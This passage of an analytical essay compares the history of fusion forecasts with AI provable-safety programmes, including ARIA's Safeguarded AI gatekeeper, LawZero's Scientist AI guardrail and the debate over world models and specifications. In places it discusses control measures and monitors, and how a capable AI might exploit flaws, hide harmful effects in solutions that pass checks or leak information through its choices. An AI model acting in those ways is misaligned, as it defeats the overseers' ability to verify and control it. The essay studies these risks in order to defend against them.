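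Adding more cases would help, but forecasters can disagree about which ones belong, a dispute nicknamed reference class tennis. The encyclopedia entry *Reference class forecasting* gives the example of predicting how long a psychology textbook will take to write. The forecaster could use the average for all books, for textbooks or for psychology textbooks. Fusion could similarly be grouped with large construction projects, new energy sources or long scientific efforts, and each choice might give a different forecast.

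### Laplace's rule

A forecaster without a good set of cases can still use the length of a programme's own record. Pierre-Simon Laplace, the French mathematician, asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. His rule treats each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and it begins by counting every possible chance as equally likely. This has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After n failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

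1 ÷ (n + 2)

If fusion research began in 1951, it had gone 75 years without a power plant by 2026. Counting each year as a trial, the chance of a plant in the next year is 1/77. The chance of no plant in any of the next ten years is

76/77 × 77/78 × … × 85/86 = 76/86

The chance of at least one plant is therefore 10/86, or about 12 per cent. This calculation uses only the length of the record, so the result would be the same if the triple product had never risen.

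The rule also gives any programme an even chance of succeeding within about as many more years as it has already run. If forecasters knew only the programme's age, we would therefore expect the predicted wait to keep matching it, as Turchi observed.

For a programme only two years old, the same rule gives a ten-year chance of success of 10/13, or about 77 per cent. We would then expect nearly eight of ten such programmes to succeed within a decade, which is far too many for ambitious research. The figure is high because the rule's starting assumption, or prior, gives the first year a 50 per cent chance of success. The ten-year chance was 91 per cent at the start, and two years of failure have lowered it only to 77 per cent. A young programme's forecast depends almost entirely on the prior because its record is too short to change the forecast much.

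### A better starting assumption

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, keeps Laplace's method but takes the first-year chance from similar past efforts. Tom Davidson wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, to forecast AI that could do virtually any mental task as well as a person. It works for other long research efforts too. If the first-year chance is 1/N, then after n years of failure the chance of success within the next m years is

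m ÷ (N + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. This formula keeps Laplace's one imaginary success. Davidson also considers using half a success, which makes each failure count twice as much. The table below applies the formula to the next ten years.

| First-year chance | Programme 2 years old | Programme 75 years old |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 77% | 12% |
| 1 in 50 | 16% | 7% |
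| 1 in 100 | 9% | 5% |
| 1 in 300 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

For his AI forecast, Davidson favours a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central estimate. At 1 in 300, the older programme's extra 73 years of failure hardly lower its chance. Under Laplace's rule they lower it much more, mainly because the rule starts from such a high first-year chance.

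The forecast then depends on how the first-year chance is chosen. Davidson considers the most relevant reference class to be ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build, which includes fusion. He lists 11 examples, with a median completion time of 75 years. Taken at face value, that median implies a first-year chance of about 1 in 76 and about a 6 per cent chance of a fusion plant in the next ten years. But the fields on his list all succeeded, and Davidson lowers his main estimate to allow for that. Fusion has the opposite selection bias, because it became a popular comparison by being late.

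His best data are for notable mathematical conjectures, each of which has roughly a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year. He gives this reference class the least weight because he doubts that solving a conjecture is much like building general AI. Forecasters may often have to choose between a reference class with good data and one that closely resembles what they are forecasting.

A reader commenting on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to the method, called the method useless because a "first trial" has no clear meaning. The objection has some force for fusion, since nobody could have opened a power plant in 1951. But a first-year chance of 1 in N also means an even chance of success within N − 1 years, so a forecaster can instead ask how long such efforts usually take. Davidson also tried models in which a field must complete several steps in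 order. These gave much lower chances at first, but after a few decades their estimates were within a factor of two of the simple version's.

The choice of starting date matters less when the assumed first-year chance is low. A supporter of private fusion could start counting in 2018, when CFS began. This raises the ten-year chance from 12 to 53 per cent under Laplace's rule, but only from 2.6 to 3.2 per cent with a first-year chance of 1 in 300.

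Counting money or effort instead of years can make a larger difference. If the next decade's spending equalled all fusion spending so far, and each dollar counted equally, Laplace's rule would give about a 50 per cent chance of success in that decade. Davidson's estimates for AI rose two- to fourfold when he counted researchers' time or computing power instead of years. This kind of count fits better with the view that low budgets delayed fusion.

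All these figures are only starting points, because Davidson's method deliberately excludes evidence of how close a field is to its goal. For fusion, that evidence includes every measured result and every unsolved problem with reactor walls and fuel.

### A mechanism without a success rate

A forecaster therefore can't estimate from fusion alone how often ambitious programmes succeed. That estimate requires many finished cases, including the failures and successes that people have forgotten.

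Fusion shows how a goal can keep receding while results improve. Researchers make progress on the parts of the problem they can measure, but the goal also depends on parts that nobody can yet test. One case can't show how often this happens. If ARC opens on time and runs reliably, this account of fusion's delay will look weaker. Until then, a forecaster who compares a new programme with fusion should find out which parts of the problem the programme's results don't cover, and whether anyone can test them.

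## What provable-safety and world-model programmes promise and have delivered

Provable-safety programmes aim to deploy an AI system only with a checkable proof that it meets a stated specification, or a proven bound on the risk that it does not. AI developers mostly rely on testing instead. They correct the dangerous behaviour they find, but testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release. The paper sets out the design that most provable-safety programmes share.

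### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The design has three parts. A world model is an explicit mathematical description of the environment, used to predict the effects of an AI system's actions. A specification is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier checks the AI system against both and produces a guarantee that other people can check.

The specification depends on the world model because an output usually does harm through its effects. The same instruction to a power station, for example, may be safe or disastrous depending on how the rest of the grid responds.

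The strongest guarantee is a proof that the system will never violate the specification. If that isn't possible, the verifier may be able to prove an upper limit on the probability of a violation. A weaker guarantee is that the verifier's estimate of the risk will get closer to the true value with more computing power.

Verification doesn't require understanding how the AI system works inside. Engineers could even use an untrusted AI to find the proof, since a short, simple program can check whether the proof is valid.

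Writing the world model is harder in some fields than others. Engineers already write models by hand for aircraft controllers. For an economy or a crowd of people, Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI would have to learn much of the model from data. They suggest a model could also list everything a person might do, without predicting which action they will take. The verifier would then have to prove the system safe in every case. Their eight proposed applications range from translating computer code to stabilising the climate.

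### What a proof covers in a small power grid

Suppose an AI system manages the battery on an island's power grid and earns money by selling stored electricity to the mainland. The world model makes three assumptions:

- In any five-minute step, the island itself takes between 0 and 4 megawatt-hours from the battery.
- A backup generator needs one step to start, and can then supply the whole island.
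- The battery's charge gauge is accurate.

The specification is that the battery never runs out while the island depends on it. Before each step the AI proposes an amount to sell, and the verifier approves the sale only if

charge − sale − 4 ≥ 4

The 4 on the left is the most the island could use during this step. The 4 on the right is a reserve in case the generator has to start during the next step. If the battery holds 20 megawatt-hours, a sale of 10 leaves at least 6, so the verifier approves it. A sale of 13 might leave only 3, so the verifier blocks it and starts the generator.

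The proof proceeds one step at a time. Suppose the battery holds at least 4 megawatt-hours when a step begins. If the verifier approves the sale, the battery still holds at least that much at the end, and the same reasoning applies to the next step. If the verifier blocks the sale, the island uses at most 4 megawatt-hours before the generator takes over. A battery that starts with at least 4 megawatt-hours will therefore never run out, whatever the AI proposes and however long it runs. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) describes a more general version, in which the verifier checks before every action that a backup controller could still bring the system to safety.

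The proof can't show that the three assumptions are true. If a storm damaged the wind turbines and the island needed 9 megawatt-hours in one step, a battery holding 6 would run out, although the proof would still be valid. The proof also doesn't cover anything the specification leaves out. For example, an AI that sold electricity at a loss all day would still meet this specification.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for an imperfect world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each of n steps, a specification that the verifier has proved will hold in reality with probability at least

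(1 − ε)ⁿ

A year contains 105,120 five-minute steps, so if ε is one in a million, the guarantee for a year is only about 90 per cent. Raising it to 99.99 per cent requires an ε of about one in a billion, and engineers would need evidence from outside the proof to justify that figure. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore also want a monitor that checks for signs that the world model is wrong and hands control to a backup system. The backup is needed because switching the AI off can be dangerous, for instance if it is driving a car.

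### The claim that proof is the only path

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the much stronger claim that proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people can.

Some advocates of provable safety start from a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel, which implies that if a statement has no proof, it must be false in at least one possible case. A computer has a finite number of states, so they reason that if nobody can prove a safety property, there must be some way to violate it. A powerful enough AI may find that way, and a malicious one would use it. People could rely on other evidence of safety, but a clever adversary can fake such evidence, whereas no AI can prove a false theorem, however intelligent it is.

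Tegmark and Omohundro claim in one place that proof is the only path that guarantees control of AGI, and in another that it is probably the only way to avoid a threat to human survival. The first claim is much easier to defend, because an approach without proofs might succeed even though nobody could guarantee it beforehand.

Their plan covers hardware as well as software. Programs would carry proofs of their own safety, and chips would run only programs that had one. Drones and machines that make DNA would also require proofs, so the plan would stop a terrorist group that designed a virus with AI at several points. They expect neural networks to be used to discover useful methods but not to run the finished systems, because networks are too messy to verify. Other AI tools would first have to turn what a network had learned into ordinary code.

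In 2023 they expected all this to be technically feasible "soon", without giving a date. Their main evidence was that AI systems proved 56.5 per cent of the theorems in a standard collection in 2020 and 82.6 per cent in 2022. That is rapid progress on finding proofs, but people had already stated those theorems formally, whereas a safety proof for a real machine first needs a world model and a specification.

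Some critics think provable safety is impossible, and *On Controllability of AI* argued in 2020 that nobody could prove an AGI safe even if it was. Tegmark and Omohundro co-wrote the 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, which concedes that its approach "may not be the only route" to safety guarantees.

### ARIA's gatekeeper

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme that tries to put these ideas into practice. David Dalrymple, the 2024 paper's lead author, designed the programme and was its first director. ARIA said the programme would develop guarantees for AI like the ones people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

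Dalrymple planned to build a gatekeeper, a system that lets another AI's actions through only if they are verified against a world model and a specification. The work would go in four steps:

1. AI models help experts to write the world model and the specification, and people audit every change.
2. Engineers train a separate AI controller for the task, such as balancing a grid.
3. Another AI searches for a proof that the risk of an unsafe outcome stays below a set limit under every starting condition the world model allows.
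4. A simple program checks the proof, and the controller goes into use only if the proof is valid.

One of his sample specifications sets the limit at one in 10,000. It counts only people whom the controller harms and who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing, which excludes accidents that would have happened anyway.

Dalrymple aimed to show a gatekeeper working in at least one narrow field by the end of the programme. It had to perform better than existing operations and cope better with disruption, in an application that would be worth billions of pounds if fully deployed. He suggested electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile phone networks as possible fields.

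Dalrymple also had a far larger hope, that governments and companies would agree to use the most advanced AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees until they had built good enough defences against "rogue AIs". He thought they might agree if the demonstrations convinced experts around the world that this route was feasible. The agreement could hold, he thought, if the wait was under 15 years and the restricted systems delivered more than 5 per cent of the value of unrestricted AI in the meantime.

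ARIA divided the programme into three parts: tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning, and applications. Its April 2025 call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI*, offered one grant of £18 million, about 30 per cent of the programme's budget, for the machine-learning stage. The money would go to a non-profit organisation in Britain with strong security, because the methods could be dangerous if misused. Up to five teams would first share £1 million and spend three and a half months preparing full proposals, though ARIA warned that it might fund none of them.

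### The change of course

ARIA cancelled the machine-learning stage in November 2025. In the agency's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every leading AI model of the past year had been more capable than he had expected. He now thought general-purpose models would soon have many of the abilities the £18 million was meant to fund, so a dedicated team was worth much less.

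Dalrymple had also told colleagues that ARIA would more likely than not select "zero successful teams". ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop at once, and the chief executive agreed. Dalrymple linked his doubts about the applicants to the falling value of the work. He doesn't say in his account whether any of the proposals would have met the original standard.

ARIA moved the £18 million into the tools. Dalrymple's new idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections on which power grids, water systems and air traffic control now depend. He chose software partly because developers can test it and learn from the results much faster than with physical systems.

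By May 2026 Nora Ammann, previously the programme's technical specialist, had become its director. Her new plan, also called *Safeguarded AI*, gives a second reason for the change, which Dalrymple had not mentioned when interviewed: timely international agreement on using gatekeepers "has become less likely". The programme therefore now concentrates on making society more resilient to advanced AI.

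She justifies the tools by arguing that AI writes software much faster than anyone can check it. She cites a test in which a single AI model rebuilt a 16,000-line program, a job estimated to take people 2 to 17 weeks. The programme's goal is for AI agents to produce proofs as well as code, and its work has three connected parts. Mathematicians are developing a common language for describing very different systems, from computer chips to epidemics. Engineers are building a database that accepts a theorem only with a valid proof. Designers are working on ways for people to inspect the specifications and assumptions, which no proof can check for them.

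For an AI controller on a power grid, a complete step-by-step proof of safety may be impractical. Ammann hopes to instead use certificates, which are compact mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check. One kind is a quantity that provably falls at every step until the grid reaches a stable state.

Ammann's plan still includes original applications such as energy and transport, and describes controllers with monitors and backups much like Dalrymple's. But cybersecurity comes first, partly because there is already evidence that proofs work there. In HACMS, an earlier American military research programme, formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter that carried people. That result came from a different programme, though, and the software needed a great deal of human labour, which ARIA now hopes AI can replace.

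### What ARIA has delivered so far

The table compares the programme's main promises with their state in late 2026. The dated milestones come from the April 2025 call.

| Promise | Made | Due | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working gatekeeper in at least one field | 2024 | End of programme | Not delivered; cybersecurity now comes first |
| International consensus on AI with quantitative guarantees | 2024 | No date | Ammann considers timely agreement on gatekeepers less likely |
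| Machine-learning organisation with an £18 million grant | April 2025 | Work during 2026 and 2027 | Cancelled in November 2025 |
| Two to four applications chosen for full products | April 2025 | July 2026 | ARIA has replaced this stage |
| Full definition of the modelling language | April 2025 | September 2026 | Still an aim in May 2026 |
| Finished software tools | April 2025 | September 2027 | Not yet due; fully funded |
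| Usable products or pilot projects | April 2025 | End of 2027 | Not yet due; ARIA is still choosing teams |
| Verified firewall | November 2025 | No date | ARIA is inviting proposals for verified security software |

The programme began in mid-2024 and ends in December 2027, so most of its time has passed. Ammann's plan reports no finished gatekeeper, verified firewall or application in use. It isn't a progress report, so it may leave out theoretical results.

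The applications are at an early stage. According to ARIA's programme web page, *Safeguarded AI*, the agency opened a rolling call for cybersecurity projects in September 2026 and expected to choose the first teams by 30 November. It had not yet named the winners of an earlier cybersecurity call. Teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group will attack each verified system to look for weaknesses. A team that starts in December 2026 will have about a year before the programme ends, enough for six cycles.

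Cancelling the machine-learning stage also left the software without its planned maintainer. Under the 2025 schedule, the new non-profit organisation would have maintained it from September 2027. Ammann lists long-term maintenance among the programme's open questions.

### Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner whose research helped create modern AI, co-wrote the 2024 paper and was scientific director of Safeguarded AI in 2025. He is also pursuing a different approach. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI that would explain and predict events without having goals of its own. One part, a world model, would generate theories to explain the data, and a second part would use those theories to answer questions.

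Scientist AI would keep many theories at once and weight each by how probable the data make it:

P(answer) = sum over all theories of P(theory given the data) × P(answer given the theory)

Suppose another AI is about to take an action, and Scientist AI has two theories about what would happen. The first is 90 per cent likely to be right and gives a 0.1 per cent chance of serious harm. The second is 10 per cent likely to be right and gives a 20 per cent chance. The overall chance of harm is about 2.1 per cent. If the safety limit were 1 per cent, Scientist AI would block the action, whereas a system that used only the more likely theory would allow it.

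Bengio and colleagues think Scientist AI could help researchers make discoveries, act as a guardrail on other AI systems, and help people build more intelligent AI safely. They also claim that more computing power would make it safer by bringing it closer to the single best solution of its training.

This approach relies on a world model, as ARIA's does, but offers a different kind of assurance. Dalrymple's gatekeeper would use a model audited by people and a proof checked by a simple program, whereas Scientist AI would use neural networks to learn its theories and estimate its probabilities. By the 2024 paper's standards, this is the weaker sort of guarantee, an estimate that approaches the right value as computing power grows. But it might work in fields too complicated for people to model by hand.

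Bengio announced LawZero, a non-profit to develop the idea, on 3 June 2025, according to TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*. It began with $30 million and more than a dozen researchers. Bengio planned to demonstrate the method first, then ask donors, governments or AI companies to fund a version as large as the leading models. He said a guardrail had to be at least as intelligent as the AI it monitored (TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*). A small demonstration would therefore not be enough to control the most capable systems.

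By January 2026 he was much more confident. According to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), he said he was convinced that people could build AI without hidden goals and increasingly sure that they could do it in a reasonable time, though he gave no date.

### What LawZero claims to guarantee

LawZero published its mathematical case that summer in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by a team that Bengio led. Ordinary language models learn to imitate what people write, including their mistakes and lies. LawZero would label its training data so that the system learned "someone claimed this" separately from "this is true". If a website claimed that a bridge was safe, the system would treat the claim as something to explain, and separately estimate whether the bridge was safe. With enough training, its estimates should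 approach the probabilities that the evidence supports.

The second part of the argument concerns motives. A prediction can change what it predicts; for example, an election forecast can influence voters. If training rewarded a system for the effects of its answers, the system could learn to manipulate people. LawZero's training would reward the system only for how well its theories explain the data, regardless of the effects of its answers. The team calls this property consequence invariance.

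LawZero's press release *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) summarises the main result as an extremely small chance, under stated conditions, that this training would produce a dangerous system. To cause serious harm, the system would have to be dishonest in a coordinated way across many separate answers, and nothing in its training would push it towards that. Separate, auditable code would carry out any actions a larger system needed to take, such as searching the internet, and a guardrail would withhold any answer it rated too risky.

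The guarantee is therefore a small probability under certain conditions, and a developer would have to show that a real training run met those conditions. The two papers, a proposal and a mathematical argument, provide no evidence that a Scientist AI as large as today's leading models would predict well enough to be useful, or that it would recognise a dangerous plan by a more capable AI.

LawZero was still working to develop such a system in November 2026, when Bengio spoke to CBS News for *We're racing towards huge dangers*. He wanted companies and governments to stop building ever more capable AI.

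## Whether these programmes resemble fusion

Fusion researchers spent decades improving a plasma they could measure, while the reactor's walls and fuel supply went largely untested. A forecaster who suspects that provable safety is heading the same way could argue in three steps:

1. The programmes make real progress on what they can measure, such as theorems proved and code verified.
2. Those measures leave out the hardest problem, which is making the world model and the specification match reality.
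3. The payoff, powerful AI that people can use because they have a proof of its safety, will therefore keep moving away while the measures improve.

Neither critics nor defenders of provable safety seem to have made this comparison in full. Defenders supply much of the evidence for the first step, critics argue for the second, and the third comes from fusion's history. The third step also assumes, without support from the first two, that better proofs will do little to speed up work on models and specifications.

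### What AI could prove by late 2026

The evidence for the first step has grown quickly. In early 2025, Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* reported that AI systems had gone from solving 26 per cent of miniF2F, a standard set of formally stated maths problems, to 63 per cent in a year. Ammann later became director of Safeguarded AI.

By 2026 AI companies were working on problems that nobody had solved. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported new results on ten open problems, found by an AI model using about $2,000 of computing in total. The model also translated each argument into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. In September OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. The model took 88 hours to find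 the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts, covering 372 groups of related results, with an announcement called *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. An unreleased model produced them while being evaluated on about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro (The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*).

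Nobody has independently verified much of this work. In late November only about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof (Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026). The panel of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release has not endorsed the findings, and OpenAI did not publish its prompts (International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*). The company withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and the other two depended on it (Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

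The first step of the argument holds even if only the formalised results survive, because those results show that AI can now find new proofs and put them in a form that a computer can check, at a scale that would have seemed far-fetched in 2023.

The same results also give some support to the second step. In pure mathematics, the specification is the statement of the theorem, every definition is exact, and there is no physical world to model incorrectly. Yet a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not match the argument in the accompanying paper (Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*). Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, so the mismatch probably did no harm. But specialists took up to four weeks to establish it. OpenAI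 has also revised 14 other manuscripts, and Mint reports that some of the problems were in the statements and hypotheses. A proof with that kind of problem can still pass a computer check, because the check does not test whether the theorem is the intended one.

### The dispute over models and specifications

Critics of provable safety think this gap will be far wider for physical systems. The two most substantial criticisms that Ammann knew of were Andrew Dickson's article *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* and a talk by the AI safety researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. She answered both, and Hatfield-Dodds and others replied beneath her article.

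Dickson mainly objects that a proof covers only a model of the world. Engineers verified that the software on the Perseverance Mars lander would run as designed, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the computer. He expects guarantees about AI in the physical world to apply, at best, to simplified models of that world.

Ammann agrees that every model is imperfect but replies that a model does not have to be exact. It might be used only to show that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which can be true even if nobody can predict the temperature itself. She calls such a model a sound overapproximation, because it allows for everything that could happen and some things that could not. It also does not need complete data about starting conditions, another of Dickson's worries, because a limit can hold for a range of them.

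Soundness has a cost. In the island battery example, a storm pushed demand from the assumed maximum of 4 megawatt-hours a step to 9. If the engineers raise the assumed maximum to D, the verifier's rule becomes

largest approved sale = charge − 2D

With 20 megawatt-hours in the battery, the AI can sell up to 12 if D is 4, only 2 if D is 9, and nothing if D is 10. A model that allows for the storm is safer but leaves the AI with little to do. Hatfield-Dodds has this kind of problem in mind when he calls the claim that useful models of this sort are feasible "risible". His judgment is more plausible for a city or an economy than for a power grid with decades of records, where it seems too strong because engineers could probably find a value of D that is both safe and useful.

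The argument about specifications has centred on machines that make DNA. Dickson does not expect anyone to build one that is provably safe, because he thinks predicting the effects of a new virus would take a simulation of an entire human body. Ammann replies that to rule out infection, a model only has to check whether any of the virus's proteins could let it enter a human cell. She admits that this test would also block some helpful gene therapies. The test covers only infection, so a sequence that codes for a toxin could pass.

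Steve Omohundro, who wrote *Provably safe systems* with Tegmark, has a simpler answer. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the machine would need a proof only that it makes nothing else. That looks achievable, but the board would still have to work out which sequences are safe, which Dickson thinks nobody can formalise.

Both replies narrow the specification, as Ammann openly acknowledges. She thinks the approach suits fields that scientists understand well, such as electricity grids and supply chains, but not chatbots or problems that depend on what particular people decide to do. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates talk about well-understood fields when arguing that the method is feasible, and about dangerous near-future AI when arguing that it is necessary. He accepts that different advocates often make the two claims. Another commenter asked what fraction of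 economically valuable work the method could cover, but got no figure in reply.

Hatfield-Dodds also says that monitoring a system for signs of trouble is an excellent idea but would be pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee. This objection is weaker, because the monitor is meant to catch errors in the world model, which the guarantee does not cover. But his point suggests that much of the safety would come from the monitor and the backup system, which engineers can build without proving anything about the main AI.

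Dickson also warns that a valid proof might describe a different machine from the one a buyer receives. The buyer cannot easily confirm that every wire matches the design or that nobody has added a back door. In 2025 Ammann proposed cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. Ammann's 2026 plan for Safeguarded AI still lists the problem as needing more work.

Omohundro replies with an argument from *Provably safe systems* that a powerful AI will probably find and exploit flaws in any complex system that has no proof of safety. This is a reason to want proofs, but it does not make them easier to obtain. If he is right and the proofs take a long time, the situation is worse than the critics think.

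Hatfield-Dodds called the whole approach "vaporware", but said he would love to see a demonstration and perhaps lose a bet. A defender replied that the charge was unfair less than a year after the 2024 paper, since no researcher had promised a significant project by then. That reply was reasonable in early 2025 but is less convincing in late 2026, when Safeguarded AI has about a year left and has not delivered a gatekeeper.

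### A measure without a threshold

Fusion researchers at least knew how far they had to go, because the Lawson condition gave them a target for the triple product. Researchers in provable safety have plenty of measures, but they don't know what value of any of them would indicate that a useful gatekeeper is possible. According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI began setting its model thousands of harder problems after its scores on existing maths benchmarks became too high to be informative. Near-perfect scores on a proof benchmark therefore do not show how close anyone is to a gatekeeper.

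Ammann's 2026 plan describes progress in terms of the kinds of system people can model and how close verified products get to everyday use. It gives no number for either and says the programme will regularly revise what counts as ambitious, so a forecaster cannot extrapolate from it to a date.

The quantity that comes closest to having a threshold is ε, the chance that the world model is wrong in any one step, which must be about one in a billion for a 99.99 per cent guarantee over a year. Confirming that by watching the system would be very slow. The probability of seeing no errors in n steps is

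(1 − ε)ⁿ ≈ e^(−εn)

If each step has a probability ε of error, the chance of completing n steps without one falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3 ÷ ε. To be 95 per cent confident that ε is below one in a billion, engineers would need 3 billion steps without an error, or about 28,500 years on one grid. Even a thousand similar grids running together would take more than 28 years.

If a monitor caught 999 of every 1,000 model errors and the backup then worked, an ε of one in a million would be enough, and 29 grids could confirm that ε in about a year. But engineers would also need evidence for the monitor's success rate. They could supplement observation with what they already know about a grid's components. Still, testing a world model resembles testing a reactor wall, because both need long exposure to real conditions, which faster work on the other parts does not shorten.

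### How far better AI can help

New magnets let companies build smaller tokamaks, but they don't make the walls last longer. Better AI could help provable safety more than the magnets help fusion, because it might assist with the models as well as the proofs.

Dickson accepts that AI will help find proofs, but he thinks the greatest difficulties come earlier, in writing models and specifications, and that help with those will come too late if it requires superintelligent AI. Ammann answers that AI already helps programmers and could help experts write models in the same way. It could suggest missing parts, point out contradictions and produce surprising cases that a draft specification would allow. But she does not want AI to do all of this work, because its mistakes, or deliberate deception, could then undermine the proof. People would have to be able to audit the result.

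Ammann's 2026 plan nearly accepts the second step of the fusion argument. According to the plan, as proofs get easier to check, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people must examine carefully. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, similarly complained that AI companies were doing only one part of the job in mathematics.

Mathematicians' recent experience suggests that human checking could become the bottleneck. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI says its model has proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematics underlying particle physics, but is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote that a colleague could not understand one of the October papers, although it was about one of his favourite problems.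 Auditing a gatekeeper would be easier in one respect, because a computer would check the proof and people would need to read only the model and the specification, though those could still be very long for a national grid.

The defenders' case is strongest for software. A program's behaviour follows largely from its code, so verifiers have to model much less of the outside world, and the main obstacle has been the labour of proving large programs correct. If AI removes most of that labour, verified software could spread quickly, and the third step of the fusion argument would fail for software.

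### A deadline that fusion did not have

A gatekeeper, unlike a fusion plant, has to be ready in time. Ammann intends the approach for AI that can greatly help people who want to cause large-scale harm but cannot discover and exploit new physics. She does not claim that a gatekeeper could contain AI once it has passed beyond that range.

Nobody knows when that will be. One question in Ammann's 2026 plan is whether to assume that leading AI models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. This isn't a forecast, but it gives a sense of the time available. The end of 2030 is about four years away, so at a slip rate of 0.5, a goal that must be met by then needs a promised date no more than about two years away.

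A safety programme could therefore fail without its goal repeatedly receding as fusion's has. Ignition at the National Ignition Facility was valuable even though it came ten years late. A gatekeeper that arrived ten years late might be useless, even if its developers solved every problem and its date never slipped again.

### Moved dates and moved goals

A slip rate compares two dates for the same goal. It works for fusion because researchers have wanted a power plant since the 1950s, but it works badly for Safeguarded AI, which changed its aim within two years of starting. The programme is still due to end in 2027, so its slip rate based on that date alone is 0, even though the date now applies to a different goal.

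In November 2024 Ilan Gur, then the agency's chief executive, said that a successful proof of concept would "materially change how we think about AI safety" (ARIA (2024)). Ammann's 2026 plan defines success more modestly, as credible demonstrations that AI can help to verify important systems, and the tools needed for them. Ammann expects other people to build the most important applications after the programme ends. The financial target has also fallen, from Dalrymple's application worth billions of pounds to hundreds of millions a year, though the two figures may not measure quite the same thing.

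Dalrymple's decision to cancel the machine-learning stage can be read as sound management. Within a year, OpenAI's results on proofs confirmed part of his reasoning. He also explained his reasons openly, and ARIA said its conviction in the programme's vision had not changed. By contrast, American fusion officials in 1993 kept their 2025 date even though they had not received the budget it depended on.

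The other reading is that ARIA dropped the benefit that mattered most for AI safety, an agreement to keep the most advanced AI behind gatekeepers. A verified firewall can protect a power grid from attackers, but it cannot control an AI that the grid's owners have put in charge. One commenter on Ammann's article said that better software security would be welcome but was "not really an AI safety agenda". Another replied that the two are inseparable, because thieves could steal a powerful model from a company with weak security and use it for their own ends. That reply justifies the new work but does not show that it achieves what the old plan was meant to achieve.

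Putting cybersecurity first also fits the fusion argument that researchers make progress where they can measure it, although the evidence here is a new goal rather than a later target date.

Both readings could be right, since ARIA may have spent its money sensibly and still left its original goal without a date. A verified AI controller running on a real grid would favour the first reading. Ammann's plan leaves open whether to invite more applications in 2027. LawZero has kept its goal but set no date, so nobody can calculate a slip rate for it either.

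### Where the comparison is too kind or too harsh

There is less evidence that these programmes can reach their goal than there was for fusion. Fusion researchers always knew that the reaction could release large amounts of energy, because it powers the Sun and, since 1952, has powered hydrogen bombs. Nobody has an equivalent example of a highly capable AI acting freely in the world under a proven limit on risk. Ammann points to applications in passenger aviation and railways, but these are much simpler systems. She also quotes the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, who argues that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because that would require a perfect measure of our own uncertainty. If he is right, the broadest version of the goal is impossible.

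Another difference is that a capable AI, unlike a plasma, might search for weaknesses in the engineers' design, for instance by hiding a harmful effect in a solution that passes every check. Ammann suggests requiring a second proof that no other solution meets the specification. The AI could then convey only one bit of information, by giving the answer or withholding it. Many practical problems have more than one good answer, so she would also accept a limit on how much choice the AI has. For example, an AI that picks one of 1,024 acceptable delivery schedules can convey 10 bits. People would still have to decide how many bits are safe.

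In other ways the comparison is too harsh. Fusion researchers get few chances to learn from mistakes, whereas a software team can attack its own verified program, find a missing assumption and release a corrected version within weeks. Partial success is also more useful in software, because a single verified component is easily copied and can protect everyone who installs it, while an unfinished fusion plant generates no electricity.

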